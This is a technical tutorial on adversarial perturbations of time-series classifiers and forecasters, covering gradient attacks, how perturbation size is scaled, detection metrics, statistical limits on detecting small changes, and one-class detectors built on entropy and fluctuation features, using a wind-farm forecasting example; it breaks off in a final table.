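# Detecting small adversarial perturbations in time series

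## Adversarial perturbations of time series and how their size is measured

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the input of a machine-learning model, computed to make the model's output wrong. Researchers first studied these perturbations in images, where changes too faint to notice can make a neural network mislabel a picture. Models that take time series as input, such as electricity demand or engine noise, have the same weakness. One defence is a detector that flags tampered inputs before they reach the model, although a small enough change leaves a series looking like ordinary data.

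### Time series, classifiers and forecasters

A time series is an ordered list of real numbers x(1), x(2), …, x(T), usually measurements taken at regular intervals. A classifier takes a series and computes a probability for each of several classes, for instance "engine fault" and "no fault". A forecaster takes the most recent values and predicts the next ones. Both often take a window, or stretch of consecutive time steps, as input.

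A wind farm might report its output to the grid operator every fifteen minutes. The operator's forecasting model uses the last day of reports, 96 values, to predict the farm's output over the coming hours, and the operator schedules other power stations to meet the remaining demand. An intruder who controls the farm's meter or its data link can shift each report by a megawatt or two before it reaches the model. A trader could profit from knowing in advance that the forecast will be wrong, and a hostile state might want to leave the operator short of reserves.

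An attacker could realistically tamper with the data behind energy forecasts. *Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2025) lists smart meters and data streams from industrial control systems among the partly trusted sources that feed these forecasts. It also cites field evidence that inverters, the devices that connect solar panels to the grid, have flaws that could let an intruder alter or fake the measurements. *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Wind Power Forecasts* (Heinrich, Scholz and colleagues, 2023) names market gain and destabilising the grid as two motives for tampering with the weather data used in such forecasts, much of which comes from public sources.

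Grid operators already check for bad data, so the attacker has a reason to keep the changes small. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks* (2019) models those checks as a limit on how much the attacker's false temperatures can differ from the true ones.

### The definition, and two standard attacks

Write x for the original series and η for the change. The altered series is

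x′(t) = x(t) + η(t), with |η(t)| ≤ ε at every time step t,

and η counts as an adversarial perturbation if the model's output is acceptable on x and wrong on x′. For a classifier, "wrong" means a different class. A forecaster is always somewhat wrong, so Su, Bao and Zhang (2026), in *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting*, use two thresholds: the forecast error must lie below the first on the original data and above the second on the altered data.

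The perturbation size ε caps the change at any single time step but not the number of steps changed. *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) therefore also limits the share of steps that the attacker may change. Su and colleagues add the requirement that each reading keep the same perturbed value in every window that contains it. A forecaster's window usually slides forward one step at a time, so each wind farm reading appears in up to 96 successive inputs. Most published attacks compute a new perturbation for every window and so give the same reading several contradictory values, which is impossible on a real data stream.

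The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes η in one step:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y))

Here J is the model's loss, a number that grows as the output moves away from the label or true value y. The gradient ∇ₓJ has one entry per time step, which is positive if raising that reading would raise the loss and negative if it would lower it. FGSM uses only the signs of these entries and moves every reading by ε in the direction that raises the loss. To a first approximation, the loss rises by ε times the sum of the entries' absolute values, which is the largest increase possible when no reading may move by more than ε. Because the sum includes every time step, many small shifts can add up to a large increase in the loss.

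The basic iterative method (BIM) repeats this with a smaller step. It recomputes the gradient each time and clips the result so that every reading stays within ε of its original value. A common variant, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts from a random point within that limit.

### The first broad study

FGSM and BIM came from image research. In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Time Series Classification*, Ismail Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues (2019) applied them to time series on a large scale. They trained a residual network, a type of deep convolutional network, on each of 85 datasets from the UCR archive, a public collection of labelled series, and attacked the test data with ε = 0.1. On average, FGSM reduced accuracy by 43.2% and BIM by 56.89%, but the paper does not specify whether these are percentage points or shares of the original accuracy. On spectra of coffee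 beans, FGSM reduced accuracy from 100% to 50%, and on spectra of cured ham, BIM reduced it from 80% to 21%.

Short series were harder to attack. The archive's Italian power-demand series have only 24 values each, and in the plotted example FGSM needed ε of at least 0.3 to change the classification. The paper's explanation is that the attacker has fewer points to alter, which fits the sum in the FGSM argument above. On recordings of engine noise, FGSM stopped working at larger ε, while BIM reduced accuracy almost to zero. This is probably because FGSM relies on the gradient at the original series, and after a large step that gradient may no longer point in a direction that increases the loss.

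An attacker may not need access to the victim's model. When Ismail Fawaz and colleagues fed the altered series to a second network with a different architecture, its accuracy fell by 38.2% under FGSM and 42.8% under BIM.

InceptionTime, a newer classifier, is also vulnerable. *Lightweight Defense Against Adversarial Attacks in Time Series Classification* (Han, 2025) tested it on the 128 datasets of the enlarged archive, with perturbations limited to ±0.1. Accuracy fell from 82.3% to 48.6% under FGSM, 45.3% under BIM and 43.7% under PGD.

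### Why ε needs a scale

Ismail Fawaz and colleagues chose ε = 0.1 heuristically, following the image literature. Pixels have a fixed range of brightness, so a given ε means much the same in every image. Time series have no fixed range, so for a wind farm's output, 0.1 could mean a tenth of a megawatt or a tenth of a gigawatt. Researchers have resolved this ambiguity in several incompatible ways.

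The most common approach is to standardise the data by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. *Towards an Awareness of Time Series Anomaly Detection Models' Adversarial Vulnerability* (2022) justifies its ε of 0.1 on the ground that the data are standardised, which makes ε a tenth of a standard deviation.

Other studies divide by the range. In *INTARG* (2026), Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues map household power data to the interval from 0 to 1, using the minimum and maximum of an initial stretch of data, and attack with ε between 0.05 and 0.15. *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (2026) notes that for network traffic features, ε = 0.05 is 5% of each feature's range in the training data, or several thousand bytes for a large byte count.

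Su and colleagues limit each change to a percentage of the reading, so ε = 0.1 allows a change of up to 10%. A reading of zero therefore cannot change, and high readings can change the most.

Zhang and colleagues multiply ε by the variance of the input. This convention is the hardest to interpret because variance has squared units. Measured in standard deviations, the permitted change is ε times the standard deviation, so it depends on whether the data are in megawatts or gigawatts. This problem disappears if the series has unit variance, but then their ε values of 0.25 to 1 allow changes of a quarter to a whole standard deviation, which seem large for perturbations they describe as "minimal".

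Some papers state perturbation limits in the data's original units. *Vulnerabilities of Power System Operations to Load Forecasting Data Injection Attacks* (2019) uses limits of 1°F and 5°F on temperature inputs, which a grid engineer can judge. By contrast, *GENADA* (Baronov, Vorobev and colleagues, 2026) uses ε of 0.3 to 0.4 on data described only as normalised, and reports that FGSM and its iterated form often leave visible high-frequency artefacts.

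The timing of the scaling also matters. In *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment*, Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues (2026) studied a classifier at CERN that reads two radiation monitors and whose software standardises each monitor's signal separately in every window. A single limit in raw units would affect the quieter monitor most, because dividing by its small standard deviation magnifies any change. They therefore set a separate limit for each monitor in proportion to its own variation. They also warn against adding perturbations after standardisation, because the software always produces signals with mean zero and unit variance, and a perturbation added later can create an input that no real signal would produce.

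Decibels put sizes on a common footing. The power of the signal is its variance σ², and if every reading moves by exactly ε, as under FGSM, the power of the perturbation is ε². The ratio in decibels is

10 · log₁₀(σ² / ε²) = 20 · log₁₀(σ / ε).

On a series of unit variance, changing every reading by ±0.1 produces a perturbation with a hundredth of the signal's power, which is 20 dB below the signal. A change of ±0.01 is 40 dB below, ±0.3 is about 10 dB below, and ±1 is as strong as the signal (0 dB). These figures assume that every reading changes by the full limit ε. BIM can leave some readings short of that limit, which makes its perturbation weaker. Altering only one reading in ten lowers the power by a further 10 dB.

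Suppose that the wind farm's output ranges from 0 to 100 MW, with a mean of 40 MW and a standard deviation of 25 MW. The same ε of 0.1 then permits very different attacks:

| Scaling of ε | Largest change at ε = 0.1 | Strength relative to the signal | Example of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 2.5 MW | 20 dB below | *Towards an Awareness of Time Series Anomaly Detection Models' Adversarial Vulnerability* |
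| Range | 10 MW | 8 dB below | Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues |
| Percentage of each value | 0 to 10 MW (4 MW at the mean) | about 14 dB below | Su and colleagues |
| Variance, data in megawatts | 62.5 MW | 8 dB above | Zhang and colleagues |
| Variance, data in gigawatts | 0.0625 MW | 52 dB below | Zhang and colleagues |

### Measures of detection

A detector receives a sample, either a whole series or a window, and flags it or lets it pass. A legitimate sample is one that nobody has tampered with. Take a test with 100 perturbed samples and 1,000 legitimate ones:

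| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbed | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Legitimate | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The detection rate is the share of perturbed samples that the detector flags, here 80%. The miss rate is the share of perturbed samples that it doesn't flag, 20%. The false alarm rate is the share of legitimate samples that the detector flags, here 50 out of 1,000, or 5%.

Many papers report a single figure, the F1 score, which combines the detection rate with precision, the share of flagged samples that really are perturbed. Precision here is 80 out of 130, or 62%, and F1 is their harmonic mean:

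F1 = 2 × 80 / (2 × 80 + 50 + 20) ≈ 0.70.

F1 depends on the ratio of perturbed to legitimate samples in the test. With 10,000 legitimate samples and the same detection and false alarm rates, the detector would raise 500 false alarms and its F1 would drop to 0.24. A detector can therefore have a low F1 despite a high detection rate. Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues report an F1 of 0.165 for a detector facing their selective FGSM attack at ε = 0.05. They explain that it still catches a large fraction of the attacks but also flags many clean samples. A detector that flagged every sample would score 0.18 if one sample in ten were perturbed.

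Most detectors compute a score for each sample and flag those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises both the detection rate and the false alarm rate. The area under the curve (AUC) summarises this trade-off over all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen perturbed sample scores higher than a randomly chosen legitimate one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Much of that area comes from thresholds that no operator would choose. If the wind farm's detector checks 96 windows a day, a false alarm rate of 5% means about five false alarms daily, and 20% means about nineteen. A detection rate at a stated, low false alarm rate is therefore more useful to the operator than an AUC.

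The abbreviation FAR has two meanings. Ma and colleagues use it for the share of attacked samples that the detector accepts, which is the miss rate, and call the false alarm rate FRR, for false rejection rate. An FAR of 3% in their paper therefore means that the detector caught 97% of the attacks. Elsewhere FAR stands for false alarm rate, which doesn't measure how many attacks the detector missed.

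## Why small perturbations overlap with legitimate samples

A detector can separate perturbed windows from legitimate ones only as far as the two groups differ, and that difference shrinks as ε decreases. Statisticians have worked out how quickly a weak signal becomes undetectable in noise, and their results set limits that apply to every detector.

### Detection as a choice between two distributions

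Let P be the distribution of legitimate windows and Q the distribution of perturbed ones. However complicated a detector is, it amounts to a set F of windows that it flags. Its false alarm rate is P(F), the probability that a legitimate window falls in F, and its detection rate is Q(F). The total variation distance TV(P, Q) is the largest value that Q(F) − P(F) can take over all possible sets F. For every detector, therefore,

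detection rate ≤ false alarm rate + TV(P, Q).

The distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. In a plot of the two density curves, it is one minus the area they share. If the distance is 0.10, a detector with a false alarm rate of 5% catches at most 15% of the perturbed windows. More training data or a larger network can't raise that limit. To catch more, the defender has to observe more, such as a longer window or a second meter.

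*Testing Imprecise Hypotheses* (Kania, Manole and colleagues, 2025) uses the same bound to prove that some signals are undetectable. A test with a false alarm rate of at most α and a miss rate of at most β needs a distance of at least 1 − α − β. For a single reading with normally distributed noise, a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation gives a distance of only 0.04. A useful detector must therefore combine many readings, and how much this helps depends on whether the perturbation's shape is known in advance.

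### Two tests on Gaussian noise

Suppose a legitimate window consists of T independent, normally distributed readings with mean zero and standard deviation σ. An attacker adds +ε or −ε to each reading, choosing the signs without seeing the readings.

If the defender knows the signs, the best test multiplies each reading by its sign, adds up the results and flags large sums. The sum has a standard deviation of σ√T with or without an attack, and the attack raises its mean by εT. The separation between the two cases, in standard deviations, is

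d′ = εT / (σ√T) = ε√T / σ.

For a false alarm rate of 5%, the defender sets the threshold 1.645 standard deviations above the legitimate mean. The detection rate is then Φ(d′ − 1.645), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

A defender who doesn't know the signs can't line the readings up, because positive and negative changes cancel. The usual alternative is an energy test, which adds up the squared readings. Smirnov (2024), in *Detecting adversarial attacks on random samples*, works out its mean and variance. In a legitimate window the sum has mean Tσ² and standard deviation σ²√(2T). The attack adds ε² per step on average, since the cross term 2x(t)η(t) averages to zero. In standard deviations, the shift is

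Tε² / (σ²√(2T)) = (ε²/σ²)·√(T/2).

Halving ε halves the separation in the known-direction test but quarters the shift in the energy test. With T = 256, σ = 1 and a false alarm rate of 5%, the results are:

| ε | Separation, known direction | Detection rate | Shift, energy test | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 6.4 | over 99% | 1.8 | 53% |
| 0.2 | 3.2 | 94% | 0.45 | 12% |
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 48% | 0.11 | 6% |
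| 0.01 | 0.16 | 7% | 0.001 | 5% |

At ε = 0.01, the energy test has a detection rate of 5%, which is no better than flagging 5% of windows at random.

No cleverer test could do much better without knowing the signs. If each sign is equally likely to be plus or minus, a reading of x is e^(−ε²/2σ²)·cosh(εx/σ²) times as likely under attack as without one. The square of this ratio has a mean of cosh(ε²/σ²) over legitimate readings, and independent steps multiply. A standard inequality then gives

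TV(P, Q) ≤ ½·√(cosh(ε²/σ²)^T − 1) ≈ ½·(ε²/σ²)·√(T/2).

At ε = 0.1 the bound is 0.057, so no detector with a false alarm rate of 5% can catch more than about 11% of the perturbed windows. At ε = 0.01 the bound is 0.0006. The approximate bound is half the energy test's shift, which explains why that test is hard to improve on. Kania and colleagues base their proof for the unknown-direction case on the same mixture of equal positive and negative changes.

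The general theory is called minimax signal detection. Marteau and Sapatinas (2014), in *A unified treatment for non-asymptotic and asymptotic approaches to minimax signal detection*, define its central quantity, the minimax separation radius. This is the smallest signal size, measured as the square root of the sum of squares, at which some test keeps both error rates below set levels for every signal of that size or more. They credit much of the theory to the statistician Yuri Ingster. For T readings of independent Gaussian noise and no other knowledge of the signal, the radius is of order σT^(1/4). Dividing by √T gives a change per step of about σT^(−1/4), or 0.25σ for T = 256. If the signal's direction were known, the change per step would be of order σT^(−1/2), or 0.06σ. These rates omit constant factors.

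If an attacker adds the same perturbation to many windows, the defender can find its direction by averaging. *Gaussian Mean Testing Made Simple* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Pensia, 2022) splits the windows into two groups, averages each group, multiplies the two averages at each time step and sums the products. Independent noise tends to cancel in this sum, while the shared perturbation contributes its square. The test needs on the order of σ²/(ε²√T) windows, so halving ε only quadruples the number required. Gradient attacks usually compute a new perturbation for each window, which defeats this averaging.

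So far we have assumed that the defender knows the legitimate distribution exactly, but in practice a meter drifts or a wind farm adds a turbine. Kania and colleagues allow the legitimate mean to vary by a limited amount. In their model, the energy test keeps its power only while this variation averages less than about σT^(−3/4) per step, or σ/64 for T = 256. A test that adds absolute values instead of squares tolerates about σT^(−1/2), or σ/16. Beyond that, every test loses power. If the baseline is uncertain by δ per step, an attack must exceed that uncertainty by an amount on the order of √(σδ) before any test can reliably detect it. A baseline uncertainty of 0.25σ therefore hides changes of around 0.5σ, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

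### Small changes with a large combined effect

The attacker does know the direction, because the model's gradient supplies it. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained the consequence with a linear model, whose output is the weighted sum Σ w(t)x(t). As with FGSM, the most damaging perturbation follows the signs, here those of the weights, and the output moves by

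ε·Σ|w(t)| = εmT,

where m is the average absolute weight. For a given ε, the effect therefore grows in proportion to the length of the window.

Random changes of the same size move the output far less. If all weights have magnitude m, adding +ε or −ε at random to each value moves the output by about εm√T, which is one-sixteenth of the aligned perturbation's effect when T = 256. Goodfellow and colleagues saw a similar difference when they trained networks to recognise handwritten digits. A network trained on images with random noise of ±0.25 per pixel, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM images with the same ε. Training on FGSM images cut the error rate on such attacks from 89.4% to 17.9%.

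The natural noise in a window also moves the linear model's output, with a standard deviation of σm√T. The attack therefore shifts the output by εmT/(σm√T) = ε√T/σ standard deviations, which is d′ again. At ε = 0.1σ and T = 256, the output shifts by 1.6 standard deviations, while the window's total energy shifts by only 0.11 of its own standard deviation. The energy shift equals d′²/√(2T), so for the same d′ it is smaller in longer windows. With T = 25,600, the attacker gets the same effect on the output from ε = 0.01σ, and the energy shift falls to 0.011 standard deviations.

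The perturbation is even harder to detect from individual readings. At the wind farm, a tenth of a standard deviation is 2.5 MW, and nobody would question a reading of 42.5 MW when the true value was 40 MW. An outlier detector that examines one value at a time flags large deviations, which this attacker does not need to make.

For a linear model, testing for a perturbation along the known damaging direction amounts to flagging extreme outputs, so the test also flags legitimate windows that produce them. Detection is even harder for a deep network because the damaging direction differs from window to window, and the defender must reconstruct it from the altered window alone.

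Many deep networks also depart from the linear argument in a more basic way, because they consist of linear pieces joined at kinks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced such networks exactly along the line from an image to its FGSM version and found that the line crossed many pieces, more than a line in a random direction did. So εΣ|w(t)| is a poor guide to how far a deep network's output will move. Small changes can still add up without exact linearity, as long as most of them push the output the same way.

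### Attackers who read the window first

The energy test relies on the attacker's changes being unrelated to the noise. An attacker who sees the complete window first can choose changes that keep the energy the same. Huang (2026), in *Focused Width in Adversarial Fake Detection*, calls this attacker an insider, and calls an attacker who must choose the perturbation before seeing the window an outsider.

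In Smirnov's simplest example, the insider has to move the window by a fixed total distance R, the square root of the summed squared changes. The insider picks at random among all windows at distance R from the original with the same sum of squares. Independent Gaussian noise has the same density in every direction, so the altered window follows exactly the legitimate distribution. This works unless the original window is shorter than R/2, and a typical window has length σ√T. Changes with a root mean square of nearly 2σ per step can therefore leave no statistical trace. Mendelson, Paouris and Vershynin (2024), in *Can we spot a fake?*, prove a general formula for highly symmetric sets of permitted changes, which gives the same limit of about 2σ√T here.

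These theorems require the attacker to change the data by a given amount, but not to damage a model. In Gaussian noise an insider can do both. Suppose that a linear classifier decides by the sign of w·x, the weighted sum of the readings. The attacker replaces x by its mirror image,

x′ = x − 2·(w·x / w·w)·w,

which turns the output w·x into −w·x. Every classification flips, yet the altered windows have the same distribution as legitimate ones, so the total variation distance is zero and no detector that sees only the window can beat guessing. If all the weights have equal magnitude and T = 256, the change per reading averages just 0.1σ.

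A real attacker would find this difficult. Real series are not symmetric in every direction, and the attacker would need a good model of their distribution. On a live stream, the attacker must also release early readings before seeing later ones.

Restrictions on the permitted changes help the defender. For an insider who must move every reading by exactly a, Smirnov divides the number line into bins of width a, labeled alternately even and odd. Slightly more than half of the legitimate readings fall in even bins. The attack moves each reading into a bin with the opposite label, which reverses the majority. For large T, this test succeeds if a exceeds πσ/√(ln T), and the insider can defeat every test if a is below πσ/√(2 ln T). An outsider's changes are detectable at a size of about σT^(−1/4), which becomes much smaller as T grows.

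The bin test is fragile, though. At a = σ, the insider can escape if allowed to leave about 1% of the readings untouched. Huang uses a smooth version of the test, a sum of cosines, to refute a conjectured formula for the detection limit. For Laplace noise, whose distribution has a sharp peak, the conjectured limit is too high by a factor of at least order T^(1/4). Detectability thus depends on the shape of the noise distribution and the attacker's exact constraints, as well as on ε.

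### What predictability gives the defender

Most real series are smoother than independent noise. A wind farm's current output, for example, is a good predictor of its output fifteen minutes later. A detector can therefore predict each reading and examine the residual, the difference between the observed and predicted values. The relevant σ is then the standard deviation of the residuals, which may be far smaller than that of the series.

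Esnaola, Perlaza and Sun (2021), in *Data-Injection Attacks*, give the exact expression for Gaussian measurements in a power grid. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the measurements and the operator knows the attack vector η, the best test has a separation given by

d′² = ηᵀ Σ⁻¹ η.

For independent noise, this reduces to Tε²/σ². Since a real operator wouldn't know η, no detector with the same false alarm rate can have a lower miss rate than this test.

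Take a series in which each reading is 0.95 times the previous one plus fresh noise, scaled so that the series has a standard deviation of 1. The prediction error has a standard deviation of only 0.31. With ε = 0.1 and T = 256, the separation now depends on the shape of the perturbation:

| Shape of the perturbation | Separation, independent noise | Separation, smooth series | Detection rate, smooth series |
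|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating +0.1 and −0.1 | 1.6 | 10 | almost 100% |
| Random signs | 1.6 | 7.1 | almost 100% |
| Constant +0.1 | 1.6 | 0.27 | 9% |

The detection rates assume a known perturbation direction and a 5% false alarm rate. An energy test on the residuals, which doesn't require knowing the signs, would still detect about two-thirds of the random-sign perturbations, compared with 6% in independent noise. At ε = 0.01, it would detect only about 5%, roughly the false alarm rate.

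A constant shift is harder to detect in the smooth series than in independent noise, because the smooth series often stays above or below its mean for long stretches. Correlation can raise the minimax detection limit. *Minimax estimation of functionals in sparse vector model with correlated observations* (2024) puts this limit at order √‖Σ‖_F for a fixed covariance matrix Σ, where ‖Σ‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. In this example, the limit is about twice as high as for independent noise with the same standard deviation. Predictability helps the defender against rough perturbations, but an attacker who can use smooth ones may be better off.

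Making a perturbation smoother usually reduces its effect on the model. A constant shift of ε changes a linear model's output by ε·|Σw(t)|, which is small if positive and negative weights cancel. Esnaola and colleagues treat this trade-off as an optimisation problem, in which the attacker minimises ηᵀΣ⁻¹η while distorting the operator's estimate by at least a required amount. FGSM does not optimise for smoothness, which is why it produces the high-frequency artefacts that Baronov and colleagues reported. A high detection rate against plain FGSM on a smooth series may therefore be largely due to the roughness of the attack.

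### Rare attacks and false alarms

Even a detector with low error rates can produce mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose an attacker tampers with 1 window in 1,000, and a detector has a miss rate of 3% and a false alarm rate of 1.5%. Of 100,000 windows, 100 are perturbed, and the detector flags 97 of them. It also flags 1.5% of the 99,900 legitimate windows, or about 1,499. Of the 1,596 alarms, 97 are real, or about 6%.

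Catching every attack would barely change the share of alarms that are real, since 100 real alarms out of 1,599 is still 6%. Halving the false alarm rate would nearly double it, to 11%. For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%. Axelsson (1999) made this argument about computer networks in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* and concluded that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for an intrusion detector.

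Small perturbations are hard to detect at a low false alarm rate because the distributions of perturbed and legitimate windows overlap. The known-direction test detects 48% of perturbed windows at ε = 0.1σ with a false alarm rate of 5%. If the defender raises the threshold until the false alarm rate is 0.1%, the detection rate drops to 7%. Combining evidence from many windows can help, but it delays the alarm.

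### Detection compared with robust classification

A defender can try either to detect perturbed inputs or to classify them correctly. Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that, with unlimited computing time, the two tasks are equivalent up to a factor of two in the perturbation size. Researchers had long regarded detection as the easier task.

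Tramèr treats the detector and the classifier it protects as one system, which outputs either a class or a rejection. The system is robust on a sample x at distance ε if it classifies x correctly and, for every altered input within ε of x, either gives the correct class or rejects. Rejecting x itself counts as an error. Suppose that such a system exists. It yields a classifier that never rejects, by the following rule:

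1. Run the system on the input x′ and output its class if it doesn't reject.
2. If it rejects, search for an input within ε/2 of x′ that it accepts, and output the class of that input.
3. If there is no such input, guess.

Suppose the attacker moves x by at most ε/2, to x′. The search in step 2 will find an accepted input, because x itself is within range and the system accepts it. The input it finds is at most ε/2 from x′, and so at most ε from x. Since the system is robust at distance ε, it assigns the correct class to any input it accepts there. The new classifier is therefore robust at distance ε/2 wherever the original system was robust at distance ε. By the same principle, an error-correcting code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

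Conversely, a classifier that is robust at ε/2 becomes a detector robust at ε if it rejects every input that has a differently classified neighbour within ε/2. This can reduce accuracy on legitimate samples, because it also rejects those within ε/2 of a class boundary.

Both constructions search through all nearby inputs, which makes them impractical for a deep network, but they need no additional training data. Tramèr argues that a lack of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power, so a detector that implies a record-breaking classifier should arouse suspicion. Of 14 published image detectors, 12 implied classifiers far more robust than the best then known. One detector for small photographs implied 75% accuracy at a perturbation size where the best classifier reached 30%. The implied robustness was so high mainly because most of the evaluations used fixed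 attacks, whereas the theorem concerns the worst case, including an adaptive attacker, who knows the detector and takes it into account.

The same check works for time series. InceptionTime was 82.3% accurate on clean series in Han's tests. Suppose someone claims to have added a detector with a 5% false alarm rate and a 5% miss rate against every possible attack at ε = 0.1. Adding these rates to the classifier's 17.7% error rate gives at most 27.7% failures, so the claim implies a classifier with at least 72.3% accuracy under any attack at ε = 0.05. A reader can then check whether anyone has built such a classifier.

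The proof requires a metric, a measure of distance that is the same in both directions and obeys the triangle inequality. The largest change at any time step is a metric. Su and colleagues instead limit the change to a percentage of each original reading, which does not give a metric because the permitted change depends on which series is treated as the original.

Tramèr states the theorem for classifiers. The step from detection to robust prediction also works for forecasters, if "correct" means within a set tolerance of the true value, because the argument doesn't depend on the number of possible outputs. The reverse step, from robust prediction to detection, gives a looser guarantee. Two acceptable forecasts can differ by twice the tolerance, so the detector must accept disagreements of that size, and a forecast it accepts may be wrong by three times the tolerance. The equivalence can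 fail for outputs more complex than a class label. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) cites a proof by Gluch and Goldwasser that for some generative tasks, detecting adversarial inputs is strictly harder than correcting the model's outputs.

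## One-class detectors built on summary features

A defender usually has plenty of legitimate data and no recorded attacks. A one-class detector needs only the legitimate data, and most designs of this kind work in five steps:

1. Cut the stream into windows, usually of the length that the protected model takes as input.
2. Compute a few numbers, called features, from each window.
3. Fit a one-class model to the features of legitimate windows.
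4. Choose a threshold for the model's score.
5. Flag every new window whose score falls beyond the threshold.

The choice of features matters most, because weather alone changes a wind farm's output far more than a small perturbation does. Changes of ±0.1 in standardised data barely affect ordinary statistics such as the mean and standard deviation, so researchers have used measures of irregularity, several of them from chaos theory.

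### Sample entropy

Sample entropy measures how often two similar stretches of a series stay similar for one more step. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Towards undetectable adversarial attack on time series classification*, give the formula

SE(w, r) = −ln(A / B).

B is the number of pairs of stretches, each w readings long, whose corresponding readings all differ by less than r. A is the number of those pairs that still meet this condition when both stretches are extended by one reading. The tolerance r is usually 0.2 times the standard deviation of the series. If every pair still meets the condition, A equals B and the sample entropy is 0.

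Suppose a wind farm reports these eight values in megawatts:

10, 30, 50, 11, 31, 51, 12, 32.

The standard deviation is 15.5, so r is 3.1. To keep the arithmetic short, let w = 1. The last reading has no successor, so only the first seven can start a pair. Five pairs are close: 10 and 11, 30 and 31, 50 and 51, 11 and 12, and 10 and 12. For each pair, the readings that immediately follow its two members are also close, so A = B = 5 and the sample entropy is 0.

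An attacker now adds +1.5 and −1.5 MW in turn, about a tenth of a standard deviation:

11.5, 28.5, 51.5, 9.5, 32.5, 49.5, 13.5, 30.5.

The tolerance hardly changes, but only three pairs are still close:

| Close pair | Next readings | Difference | Match continues? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5 and 9.5 | 28.5 and 32.5 | 4 | No |
| 51.5 and 49.5 | 9.5 and 13.5 | 4 | No |
| 11.5 and 13.5 | 28.5 and 30.5 | 2 | Yes |

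Now A = 1 and B = 3, and the sample entropy has risen from 0 to ln 3, or about 1.1.

If the attacker adds only ±0.5 MW, all five original pairs and their successors stay within the tolerance, so the sample entropy remains 0. A perturbation of size ε can change the difference between two readings by up to 2ε. This equals the whole tolerance of 0.2σ when ε = 0.1σ, but only a tenth of it when ε = 0.01σ. Most published tests use a perturbation of 0.1 on standardised data, which is therefore large enough to change sample entropy substantially. In a long, noisy series, some pairs always lie near the edge of the tolerance, so the effect on sample entropy shrinks gradually with ε.

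### Detrended fluctuation analysis and the Hurst exponent

Detrended fluctuation analysis (DFA) measures how far a series wanders over short and long stretches. It starts from the running total of deviations from the mean x̄,

y(t) = Σᵢ₌₁ᵗ (x(i) − x̄),

cuts y into boxes of w steps and fits a straight line in each box. If ŷ_w(t) is the fitted value at step t, the fluctuation is

F(w) = √( (1/T) · Σₜ (y(t) − ŷ_w(t))² ).

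F(w) usually grows roughly as w^α. The exponent α is about 0.5 for independent noise and 1.5 for a random walk, in which each reading is the previous one plus noise. Detectors use either α or the values of F(w) at a few box sizes.

An alternating perturbation repeatedly adds ε to the running total and then removes it. This produces a ripple with a fluctuation of about ε/2 at any box size w, which matters only where the original fluctuation F(w) was small. For example, a smooth series with F(8) = 0.05 and F(128) = 3.2 has a scaling exponent α of 1.5. Changes of ±0.1 raise F(8) to about 0.07 and leave F(128) almost unchanged, so α falls to about 1.38. With changes of ±0.01, α is 1.498. Because the squares of the two fluctuations add, a perturbation one-tenth the size has about one-seventieth of the effect on α.

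The Hurst exponent is a related measure, named after a hydrologist who studied the floods of the Nile. For a stretch of n readings, let R be the range of the running total y, its maximum minus its minimum, and let S be the standard deviation of the readings. The average of R/S over many stretches grows roughly as

R/S ≈ C · n^H,

where C is a constant and H is the Hurst exponent. A value near 0.5 indicates no long-term memory, and a higher one means that above-average readings tend to follow each other. The alternating perturbation moves y by at most ε, so it has little effect on R. It raises S from s to √(s² + ε²). With ε = 0.1, that is an increase of 0.5% if s = 1 but 41% if s = 0.1, so the estimate of H changes mainly through short, quiet stretches.

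### Two ways to draw the boundary

A one-class support vector machine (SVM) compares the features z of a new window with those of stored legitimate windows zᵢ. With the usual kernel, or measure of similarity, its score is

g(z) = Σᵢ αᵢ · exp(−γ‖z − zᵢ‖²) − ρ.

Each term is large if z is close to zᵢ and nearly zero if z is far away. Training chooses the weights αᵢ and the cut-off ρ, and the detector flags z if the score is negative. The same constant γ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance throughout the feature space.

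The local outlier factor (LOF) compares the density around a window with the density around its neighbours. It finds the k nearest legitimate windows and takes the average distance to them. (If a neighbour's own k-th nearest neighbour is farther away than the new window, LOF uses that larger distance instead.) The density is one divided by this average, and

LOF(z) = average density around the k neighbours / density around z.

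A LOF near 1 means z is about as crowded as its nearest neighbors. Suppose the features of sunny days at a solar plant lie about 0.1 apart and those of cloudy days about 1 apart. A window 0.5 away from the sunny group has a LOF of around 5, while a window 0.5 away from the cloudy group has a LOF near 1. LOF can therefore flag a small departure from a tight group of legitimate windows even if other legitimate windows are widely scattered.

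Both models need a threshold. LOF software usually takes a "contamination" level and sets the threshold so that this share of the training windows falls outside. The parameter ν in the one-class SVM works similarly, setting an upper limit on the share of training windows outside the boundary. If the training data are all legitimate and new data resemble them, either setting is roughly the false alarm rate. The false alarm rate, f, limits the F1 score. If half of the test windows are perturbed and the detector catches all of them, F1 is 2/(2 + f).

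| Contamination or ν | False alarms at 96 windows a day | Highest F1 with half the windows perturbed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | one every three weeks | 1.00 |
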